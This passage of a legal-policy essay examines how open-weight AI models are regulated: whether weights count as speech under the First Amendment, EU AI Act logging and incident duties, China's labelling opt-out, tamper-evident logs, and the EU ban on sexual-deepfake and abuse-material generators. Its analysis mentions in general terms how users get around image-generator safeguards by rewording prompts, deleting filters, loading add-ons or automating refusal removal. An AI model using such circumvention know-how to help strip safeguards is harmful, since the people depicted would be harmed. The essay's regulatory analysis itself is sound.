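The answer to the second disagreement probably depends on the field. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it within hours and send the fix to everyone, so giving both sides a strong model may favour defence. Anthropic argues that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. Neither claim is certain, but the difference is a good reason to judge models by what they can do in each field instead of arguing about openness in general.

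In its headline, Techdirt accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. It argues that restrictions would leave developers around the world building on Chinese models instead of American ones. Both sides have strong commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models.

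A test that treats open and closed models alike can still have unequal results. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company that hosts its model can pass by showing that its filters and monitoring stop nearly all such requests. The company that wants to publish its weights fails because it cannot count those safeguards, which anyone who downloads the model could remove. The unequal results reflect a real difference in risk, although to an open-weight developer the test looks like a ban on publishing weights.

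Anthropic does not specify what should happen when a model fails a test. If the law only requires developers to test and publish the results, they still decide whether to release the model. If the model must pass before release, the government decides, and the test is in effect a licence. Lawmakers could reasonably start by requiring worst-case tests and disclosure for the most capable open models, and reserving the power to block a release for a few severe dangers defined in advance. This would do little about models published abroad. Anthropic concedes that effective testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible.

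### Whether model weights are speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If weights count as fully protected speech, courts would apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the weights of language models qualify as protected speech. He distinguishes the weights, which are data, from the algorithms that run a model, which resemble instructions and get weaker protection. He argues that the weights represent a huge body of human writing, and that the developer chooses what to include and how much emphasis to give it, much as an editor compiles an anthology.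 In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use weights to make a machine do something, not to communicate with each other. The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s despite export restrictions. A federal appeals court sided with him because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the parties then settled, but other courts adopted much of the opinion's reasoning.

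Nobody can read billions of weights in that way. Rozenshtein adds that an object, such as a padlock, does not become speech just because it is an excellent way to explain how it works.

Paradis argues that people's inability to read weights proves little about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the numbers in a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects music and pictures. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a CD player reproduces a particular work that someone chose to record, while a language model produces new text that its developer never saw and might reject. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare commentary by legal scholars, makes a similar point about outputs, although it accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

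Rozenshtein describes what most people do with weights better than Paradis does, but he accepts that a restriction on weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using a model at all. If someone published weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would also apply, though the government could still win under a less demanding test. Paradis does not think his view prevents the government from regulating models. He notes that laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny in national security cases, and he limits his argument to language models. On his view, models of protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data receives, so a rule about some biological models might be easier to defend than one about chatbots.

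The Supreme Court has not decided the question. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Disclosure duties are less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than licensing, though not immune. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a ruling that California's law on training-data summaries probably does not violate the First Amendment. The court treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform potential customers for AI models. That reasoning may help defend SB 53, but a report on catastrophic risk is less obviously consumer information than a list of datasets. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure rules may still face constitutional problems.

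Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that lawmakers build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the legal status of weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require approval of films before screening only if the censor decided quickly, had to justify any ban and faced prompt review by a court. A licence for weights could follow the same pattern, with published criteria, a fixed deadline after which the developer may release the model, and review by a judge who can examine classified evidence. The August framework would be a poor model for such a law because its criteria are unpublished.

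## Who must keep logs, and what can be logged

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events while a system runs. It can show who switched off a filter and when, which tests before release cannot. Only someone with access to the running system can keep a log, so a company that just publishes weights usually has no logs of how people use them. The AI Act requires companies to keep only the logs they control. This spares developers an impossible duty, but it also means there may be no record of what a downloaded model did.

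### Four kinds of record

The term "record-keeping" covers several things that different people hold:

- Development records describe how a company built and tested a model or system.
- Usage logs cover requests, outputs, errors and the results of filters.
- Records of changed safety settings show who turned a safeguard on or off, and when.
- Incident reports describe a harm after it has happened, and its likely cause.

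For the image generator and its three releases, the holders are as follows.

| Record | A: own website | B: cloud service | C: downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development records | The company | The company for the model; the business customer for its own app | The company |
| Usage logs | The company | The company or its cloud host; the customer for activity inside its app | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to log |
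| Changed safety settings | The company, since only its staff can change them | The company and the customer | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to log |
| Incident reports | The company, from its logs and from complaints | The company and the customer, each with part of the evidence | The company knows only what users, victims or journalists tell it |

In release B, the company can see that a photo app has turned off the violence filter, but it may not know which of the app's users made a particular picture. The app maker knows its users but may not know what the company's filters detected. To trace a picture, both parties need a request number that appears in both logs.

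In release C, the company could add a component that reports each use to its servers. A user could delete that component as easily as they could delete the filter, and anyone who chose a local model for privacy probably would.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. These systems include many tools for hiring, education, credit and policing. A general image generator is not high-risk, so these rules do not require logs in any of the three releases.

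Suppose a software company uses another developer's open-weight language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool includes a check that warns the employer if women or older people consistently rank lower. Under the rules, the software company is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

Article 12, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the tool to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the tool in use. Switching off the bias check would probably be one of these events, because it could create a risk of discrimination.

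Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems decide what to record according to the system's purpose. The article does not expressly require the hiring tool's provider to store every CV or prompt.

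The provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how employers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

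The provider must keep the technical documentation and quality management records much longer, for ten years after it puts the tool on the market. An authority investigating a hiring decision from two years ago could therefore find a full account of how the provider tested the tool, but no record of how the tool ranked the applicants.

### When the high-risk system is downloadable

If the software company hosts the hiring tool, it probably controls most of the logs and must keep them. If employers download the tool and run it on their own machines, the company must still build the logging function and explain how to use it. But the company has no logs to keep, and Article 19 requires nothing more of it. Each employer must keep the logs from its own use of the tool.

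An open-source licence does not change this, because Article 2(12) excludes high-risk systems from the open-source exemption. But Articles 12 and 19 do not apply to the developer of the underlying language model, since it published weights rather than a hiring tool.

An employer could also turn the logging off, leaving no automatically generated logs for Article 26(6) to cover. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so the provider should state clearly that logging has to stay on. An employer that deletes the logging function may also make a substantial modification, which the Act defines partly as an unplanned change that affects compliance with requirements such as Article 12. The employer could then take on the provider's duties for the altered tool.

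Authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls, so one request to the provider of a hosted tool may produce records from hundreds of employers. With a downloaded tool, authorities have to find the employers first, and the provider may not have a list of them.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The information can come from deployers or other sources, so a provider without usage logs still has to look for problems. The software company could ask employers for regular summaries, set up an address for complaints and test its own copy of the tool as new kinds of CV appear. It would learn less than a company that hosts its own tool, and it would depend on employers who may not want to report their mistakes.

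Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if the system caused the breach only indirectly. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident, even without physical harm.

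The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers who identify a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. This matters most for downloaded tools, because the provider may learn of the incident only from the employer. Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report incidents to the AI Office.

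The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. A record of settings helps here. If someone turns the bias check back on after a complaint, the record still shows that it was off when the tool ranked the applicants.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. The deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley.

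The postponement covers Articles 12, 19 and 26, along with the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter of the Act, but they will apply to few systems until those classification rules take effect.

Older systems can stay exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying more units without extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. A downloadable hiring tool released in November 2027 might therefore remain available for years without a logging function.

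Lawmakers postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what an adequate log contains. The European standards bodies approved their first standard for the Act in June 2026, but it covers quality management, not logging (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

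Two logging standards are in development. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems record events, and prEN 18229-1 adapts it to Article 12 for Europe. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), the German standards body's project page, also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. European publication is planned for 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. If both are on time, providers of hiring tools will have about six months to build what the standards describe.

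The drafts give a fair idea of what to expect. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, suggests that a log entry can contain the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. It gives a user overriding the system as an example of an event. Providers would have to explain how they chose which events to log, how privacy limits what they log and what the system does if the log fails, for instance because its memory is full.

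The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more useful for disabled safeguards. It counts a change in security status as an event, as well as an expected change that does not happen. A filter that should have checked a request but never ran would therefore count. Under the draft, a good log lets an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version put on the market, which would be difficult if the log left out a disabled safeguard.

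CEN also goes beyond the six-month minimum. If harm could be irreversible, the provider would have to set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. This could matter a good deal for hiring, because rejected applicants may not suspect discrimination until they compare their experiences a year later.

### China's rule for users who opt out

Since September 2025, China has required many services that generate text, images, audio or video to label their output visibly as AI-made. Providers may leave this safeguard off at a user's request under Article 9 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. It must then keep the relevant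 logs for at least six months.

The official text specifies that these logs include information about who received the content. The English translation in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, omits this detail, although it is the most useful part of the logs (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

The opt-out covers only the visible label. Under Article 5, the provider must still put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If an unlabelled picture later causes trouble, investigators could read the number from the file and ask the provider to identify who received it. This works only if nobody has deleted the number, although Article 10 forbids anyone to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so.

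The rule leaves much to the provider. It does not specify who qualifies for unlabelled content or when the six months begin, and it does not require a reason for the request or require the provider to agree. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article in which the Chinese official Yu Yonghe wrote that the main services had labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months. He gave no figure for opt-outs, so it is hard to judge how often companies use the rule or how well they keep the logs.

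Even so, it is a good template for rules on adjustable filters. The EU could let a host turn off a filter for a customer who accepts responsibility in writing, if the host records the decision and the recipient. Filters against material that no customer may lawfully make would have to stay on. Such a rule would work for release B, where a host stands between the model and the customer. It would not work for release C, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no host to grant permission or keep the log. China's rule has the same limit, because Article 9 applies to providers of online services.

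### A log entry for a disabled filter

A useful record of a changed setting can be very short. In the example below, the host of release B turns off the violence filter for a medical publisher.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 January 2027, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Event | Safety setting changed; severity high |
| Source | Customer account 4471, textbook project |
| Model version | Image generator 3.2 |
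| Filter version | Violence filter 1.8 |
| Old setting | Block medium and high severity |
| New setting | Off |
| Requested by | Customer's administrator, ID 02 |
| Approved by | Host's reviewer, ID 118 |
| Reason | Code M2, medical illustration |
| Approval ends | 30 June 2027 |
| Keep until | 31 December 2027, or six months after the filter is back on, if that is later |
| Prompt text | None |

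The log includes the filter version because an update can change what counts as medium severity. It records the reason as a code because a free-text explanation might reveal an unpublished book or a patient's case. Separate entries for the request and the approval make it harder for either side to blame the other later.

The retention period needs the most care, and it should start when the filter comes back on. If the host counted six months from the day the filter was turned off, it could delete the entry on 11 July 2027. If the publisher then got an extension and kept the filter off until the end of the year, the host would have no record of the decision for almost half the time the filter was off.

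Where customers can change the filter for a single request, as on Azure, the host also needs a line for each request, with the time, a request number, the settings in force and whether the filter passed the picture, blocked it or did not run. At 200 bytes a line, a service with a million requests a day would produce 200 megabytes daily and about 37 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason not to keep these records, though ISO/IEC warns that logging can slow a system down and make it more complex.

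These records would show when the publisher's account ran without the filter and who allowed it, but not what the publisher made. To investigate a complaint about a particular picture, an investigator would need a way to link the picture to the request, such as a request number in the file. Some companies may also log their outputs so that they can later recognise them as AI-made.

### Privacy and customers who pay for no retention

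Logs can also harm users. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a company that stores those conversations for six months gives thieves, curious employees and governments a chance to read them. EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to the log entry above, because it contains no conversation. Its ID numbers refer to real people, so it does contain personal data, but a business can reasonably expect a record of which administrator changed a safety setting. The case for storing full prompts is much weaker. A host might keep prompts briefly when a classifier detects signs of serious abuse, as Google does for some of its customers, rather than keeping everyone's.

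CEN's longer retention period for irreversible harm is harder to reconcile with data protection. The hiring tool's provider cannot know which applicants will complain, so it would have to keep records on all of them. It could reduce the privacy risk by storing only the ranking, the tool's version and the state of the bias check, while the employer keeps the CVs separately under its usual rules.

Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, pay for a service that does not retain their prompts. A host can promise these customers that it will store no prompts or outputs and still record its own settings, such as whether it turned off a filter for their account. For high-risk systems, a contract cannot waive the six-month minimum for keeping logs, because only other EU or national law can change it.

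The main difficulty is a customer that wants both no filter and no stored prompts. If that customer misuses the model, the host will know that it removed the filter but will have little chance of finding out what happened next. A host could offer either option without conditions but set conditions for offering both. For example, it could require the customer to keep the logs, as customers do for Google's "Cyber Permissive" model, and to let an auditor inspect them after a complaint.

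Hashing is another compromise. A hash function turns any text or file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can recover the file from the string. A host that stores only the hash of each picture its service makes cannot look at the pictures, but if the police bring it one, it can check whether the service made that exact file.

Hashes give limited protection. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash, so an edited image no longer matches the original. An attacker can also recover short prompts by guessing them. If a hashed entry contains only a person's name, a computer can hash a list of ten million names in seconds and look for the match. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Even then, the host can often link a hash to a customer, so data protection law may still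 apply.

### Logs on the user's own computer

The AI Act does not require every downloaded model to log its use and send the results to the developer or an authority, and its exemption for personal use means that private users do not have to keep logs. Such a requirement would be surveillance of people's private computers, including those of doctors, lawyers and journalists who chose a local model to protect their clients or sources. It would also miss the people it was meant to catch, who would remove the logging or use an older copy.

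Requiring logs is more reasonable for organisations that use a downloaded model for regulated work. An employer that ranks applicants already keeps payroll and tax records, and logging its hiring tool's use is a similar burden. But the employer controls the computer, so it can delete embarrassing entries.

A tamper-evident log makes such deletions visible. Each entry gets a check value, which the software calculates by hashing the entry together with the previous check value:

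check value of entry n = hash(entry n + check value of entry n − 1)

Suppose entry 57 records that a manager switched off the bias check, and the manager later deletes that entry. The check value of entry 58 depends on that of entry 57, so it no longer matches the remaining entries. Changing one word of entry 57 would also cause a mismatch.

The manager could hide the deletion by recalculating every check value from entry 57 onwards. To guard against this, the employer can send the latest check value each day to an outsider, such as the tool's provider or an auditor. The check value contains nothing readable about the applicants. If the recalculated log does not match the value from the day before the deletion was discovered, the outsider knows that someone has rewritten the log.

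Deleting old entries on schedule would break the chain too. The employer can avoid this by starting a new chain each month and deleting each chain whole when its retention period ends. It can also keep personal details in a separate file and put only their hashes in the chain, so it can erase one applicant's data without breaking the chain.

Even with these measures, someone with full control of the computer can feed false events into the log or run a second copy of the tool without logging. Daily check values would reveal that a log had stopped, but not that an unlogged copy existed. An authority that suspects a hidden copy would have to compare the log with other evidence, such as the number of applicants the employer rejected that month.

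## The EU ban on systems without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

A log can prove that a safeguard was off, but only after the harm has occurred. The AI Act now applies earlier for two kinds of output. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that can easily produce such material and lack adequate safeguards against it. The ban works well for a generator that a company runs itself. For one that people download, the outcome depends on how much a user may change before the developer stops being responsible, and on whether a file of weights is an AI system. The Act leaves both questions open.

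### From Grok to the July amendment

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that asks new users only for an email address, gives them the first few pictures free, and doesn't require the consent of the person in the photograph.

Nudification apps had been spreading for years, but a mainstream chatbot, xAI's Grok, drew the most attention. In early 2026, people used Grok, which is built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people, including children. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images.

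The European Commission was not convinced at first that it needed a new ban. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), already gave some protection. Negotiators nevertheless reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Euronews, 2026), and Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, which also postponed the rules on high-risk systems. By December, Virkkunen was defending the ban, arguing that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

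Politicians were among the targets. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It counted 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category that includes search results for pages that may never have held a picture. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, a page linked to a nudification app next to their biography or portrait.

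### What the two prohibitions cover

Both prohibitions are in Article 5(1) of the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that particular use of AI. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as a 2011 EU directive defines it.

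The second prohibition is wider because it has no exception for consent and does not require an identifiable child. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from a network of 58 hotlines that handle reports of such material, points out that AI tools can produce realistic abuse images without starting from any photograph of a child. The main exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime.

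*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons for the amendment and explains the limits of point (ba). Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. According to recital 12, intimate parts include the genitals, bare buttocks and bare female breasts. The ban does not cover pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity, so a system that puts a real colleague in a bikini does not break it, even if the picture is humiliating. The ban also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but it still covers a lifelike nude of a real politician in an absurd setting, such as on the moon.

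Paragraph 1b of Article 5 makes an exception for AI edits that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an existing nude photograph or replacing its background. The exception applies only to point (ba), so it does not cover the same edits to an image of child abuse.

### When a provider breaks the ban

Paragraph 1a narrows both prohibitions. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. An app labelled as a photo editor but advertised by showing how it undresses women in photos has a banned purpose, even if its terms of use forbid this.

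A provider of a general system breaks the ban only if three conditions all hold:

1. The banned output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training, capabilities or features.
2. A user can get that output "without requiring significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

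A provider can therefore offer either a generator that cannot make such pictures unless someone substantially alters it, or a more capable one with good safeguards. Recital 12 states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

A product's features matter as well as its model. A generator that accepts uploaded photographs can depict anyone whose picture is online, while one that accepts only text can usually depict only people who appeared often in its training data. Leaving out photo uploads would protect most private individuals, but not celebrities. It would not address the prohibition in point (bb), which applies regardless of who the child is.

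The Act sets no maximum error rate for "reliably prevent". Suppose users ask a large service 10,000 times a day to undress someone in a picture, and its safeguards stop 99.9% of the attempts. The service still produces ten banned pictures a day. A victim's lawyer would argue that this is not reliable prevention. The provider would point to recital 12, which also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

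Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A company cannot defend a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak. But the state of the art is far from perfect. Köver cites OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block requests for nude pictures of a person, but says users can get around the blocks.

Safeguards against child abuse material are harder to demonstrate because companies can rarely test for it lawfully. Under Recital 13, such testing is legitimate only where national law provides a defence.

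### Which safeguards count

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards but does not make any of them compulsory. They differ greatly in how well they survive a download.

| Measure in recital 12 | Service the company runs (A and B) | Downloaded copy (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Limits what the model can draw | Stays in the weights; fine-tuning can restore the ability |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline requests | Stays in the weights; usually cheap to undo |
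| Safe prompt design and output controls | The company controls them | The user can change them |
| Runtime guardrails, classifiers and filters | The company decides whether they run | The user can delete them |
| Usage restrictions | The company can close an account | The company depends on its licence |
| Abuse detection | The company can look for patterns across requests | The company sees nothing |
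| Acting on complaints | The company can block a user and repair the system | The company can publish a new version and ask websites to remove altered copies |

If users find a way around the safeguards, the provider must respond once it notices the problem or someone reports it. Recital 12 limits this duty to what is reasonable for the system, including its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The developer of an open generator therefore doesn't have to recall every copy, which would be impossible. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to track and report misuse, within the limits of data protection law.

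The recital makes an allowance for open releases only in its sentence about correcting misuse. Its standard for preventing misuse does not mention how a provider distributes its system. A developer could argue that the form of release still matters, because preventive measures need only be reasonable "for the specific AI system". The safer reading is that an open developer gets some leniency only after release.

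### The ban applied to releases A and B

The ban raises few legal doubts for the company that runs the image generator on its own website, because the website is an AI system and the company is its provider. If ordinary requests produce sexual images of real people, the company needs safeguards to prevent this and has to fix them when people get around them. A service like Grok is in the same position.

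In release B, a customer can switch off the filters by changing a setting. That is hardly a "significant technical modification", so the company should keep a filter on for the banned material even when a customer turns off the others. Black Forest Labs already does this on its API for FLUX.1 Kontext [pro]. The medical publisher can still turn off the violence filter, because the ban does not cover violence. It can also make anatomical nudes that do not show an identifiable person.

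Azure's single filter for all sexual content is harder to reconcile with the ban, because an approved customer can turn it off completely. Microsoft could argue that its approval process and account monitoring are adequate safeguards in themselves, and recital 12 lists usage restrictions and abuse detection. That argument is weaker for a customer that also has permission to avoid human review.

A customer might have a lawful reason to want such a filter off. For example, a film studio might use AI to alter an intimate scene with the actors' explicit consent. Under recital 12, the provider of a system intended to make intimate material should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A cloud host could similarly ask the studio for signed consent forms before changing the filter, and keep a record of the decision.

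The ban also applies directly to a customer that sells its own photo app built on release B. The customer may rely on the host's permanent filter, but should check that it works with the app's own features, such as a button for editing faces. Whether the host is also responsible depends on what it supplies. A host that offers a finished tool provides a system, but one that offers only an API could argue that it supplies a model and that the app maker alone provides the system, a question Article 5 does not settle.

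### How much a user has to change in release C

The company behind release C publishes its weights with a filter program. If the package includes a window for typing prompts, and so counts as a system, and the model can draw realistic nudes of real people without the filter, the company's position under the ban depends on whether deleting the filter is a "significant technical modification". The Act does not define that term.

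Two similar tests elsewhere in EU rules are of little help. "Substantial modification" mainly concerns high-risk systems. Almost no fine-tuning meets the European Commission's one-third test for modified general-purpose models. If the same test defined what is significant here, the developer of an open image generator would be responsible for nearly everything that anyone fine-tuned it to do.

It makes more sense to measure the skill, data, time and computing a change requires. The likely answers on that basis follow.

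| What the user does | What it takes | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a request to get past the filter | A few attempts | No |
| Turns off the filter in a menu | One click | No |
| Deletes the filter program | Seconds or minutes, and no training data | Probably not |
| Loads an add-on that someone else has made | A download and a few clicks | Unclear |
| Fine-tunes the model on a new set of images | Suitable images, computing power and some skill | Probably yes |

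On the third row, the developer of release C could argue that deleting a filter changes the software and is more than choosing a setting. If a removable filter never counted, an open generator that can draw nudes might have no adequate safeguard available, yet under recital 12 open-source releases are clearly meant to continue. However, deleting a filter takes almost no effort, and everyone who works with open models expects it to happen. Recital 12 requires safeguards to take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant modification, and a filter this easy to remove meets that requirement poorly.

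The second argument is stronger, and accepting it would not amount to a ban on open image generators. A developer could leave sexual images out of the training data and add the filter as an extra layer. Anyone who deleted the filter would then have a model that draws nudes badly or not at all. Leaving them out would also help against child abuse material, which a model can otherwise produce by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult nudity. Developers of tools for life drawing or medical illustration would be hurt most, since they have good reasons to want nudity in the data.

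Someone could still fine-tune the cleaned model on lawful pornography. If that counts as a significant modification, the developer of release C has not broken the ban, even though it could easily foresee this. Cleaning the model therefore does more to protect the developer from liability than to protect victims, but it does keep the ability out of the version most people download.

What counts as significant may also change over time. Removing refusals from language models, for example, became easier once a tool automated much of the work. A modification that takes an evening and some skill when a model comes out might take one click a year later. The ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, which suggests judging the system as it was at that time. A developer would then have to repeat the assessment for each new version it releases.

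### Add-ons made by other people

Many changes to image generators come as LoRAs, small files of extra weights that a user loads alongside the original model. A LoRA can make the model imitate a style of painting, for example, but someone can also train one to undress people in images.

Suppose the developer of release C removed sexual images from its training data, and a stranger publishes a LoRA that restores the model's ability to generate them. Making the LoRA took data and skill, but using it takes a few clicks. If only the last user's effort counts, the developer could fall under the ban because of a file it did not make and cannot delete. If the stranger's work counts too, the output still required a significant modification, and the developer remains outside the ban. The second reading is fairer, and it fits the wording better because the text refers to what the output requires, not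 to who does the work.

The maker of the add-on has a much weaker case on the merits, since the add-on is plainly meant to produce banned pictures. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary on the ban, treats the maker as the provider of a prohibited system and considers it illegal to upload the file to platforms available in the EU. Köver similarly writes that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model has created a new system and is liable for it.

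Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 contains such a rule. The general definitions lead to the same result if the person offers a working app or website for undressing people. They may not if the person only uploads a LoRA, which does nothing without a separate model and is less like a complete system than the model itself. A hobbyist who shares a file and earns nothing from it may also not meet the Act's requirement of commercial activity, though someone who sells downloads or subscriptions would.

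### Whether bare weights are a system

Article 5 applies only to AI systems, so a developer that publishes just a model's weights can argue that the ban does not apply to it, however easily the model produces sexual images of real people. Alexandersson also thinks it is unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone.

If the argument is right, a developer that packages its weights with a simple interface and a filter has released a system and must show that its safeguards are adequate, while a competitor that publishes the same weights alone has released only a model. Unfortunately, this puts the greater legal risk on the more careful developer, whose easiest way to avoid it is to publish the weights without the interface or filter.

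An authority could resist this result. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Weights that come with a short script for generating pictures from text arguably meet that definition, even without a graphical interface. The authority would then look at what an ordinary user can do with the download rather than how the file is labelled. This reading makes more sense for releases that work after a few commands, but it weakens the distinction between models and systems on which much of the Act rests, and a court would have to decide whether to accept it.

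Even on the narrow reading, the ban applies to any company that builds the weights into an app for the EU market. That company is the provider of a system and needs its own safeguards. The narrow reading mainly leaves out people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

### People who use the system

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Recital 12 confirms that this includes a deployer who gets around a safeguard to make it. The recital excludes accidental generation and lawful use of a system whose provider should have installed better safeguards. For example, a design studio that makes furniture advertisements with an unfiltered copy of release C does not break the ban.

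The Act's duties for deployers do not extend to purely personal use. Article 5 therefore covers an employee who makes a fake nude for a gossip website, but not someone who makes one of a neighbour at home. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images, and Alexandersson writes that a person who makes one on a home computer directly breaches the Act. Both statements are too broad because they include personal use.

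The neighbour may still have a remedy under national law. Alexandersson expects national criminal law to deal with most private users, and gives Sweden's offences of unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography as examples. These laws matter much more than the AI Act for a person who deletes a filter at home.

### Too broad or too narrow

AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, warned during the negotiations against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, the group argued that such liability would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few dominant large companies. The final text meets much of this objection. It does not hold a developer responsible for output that requires significant modification, and it calls only for corrections that suit the form of release. But these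 protections depend on terms that may be unclear, and a small developer may not be able to afford a lawyer to interpret them.

Alexandersson objects more generally that a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, and that companies facing enormous fines will block too much. He also fears that lawmakers will later use the same controls against other content, and that people will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

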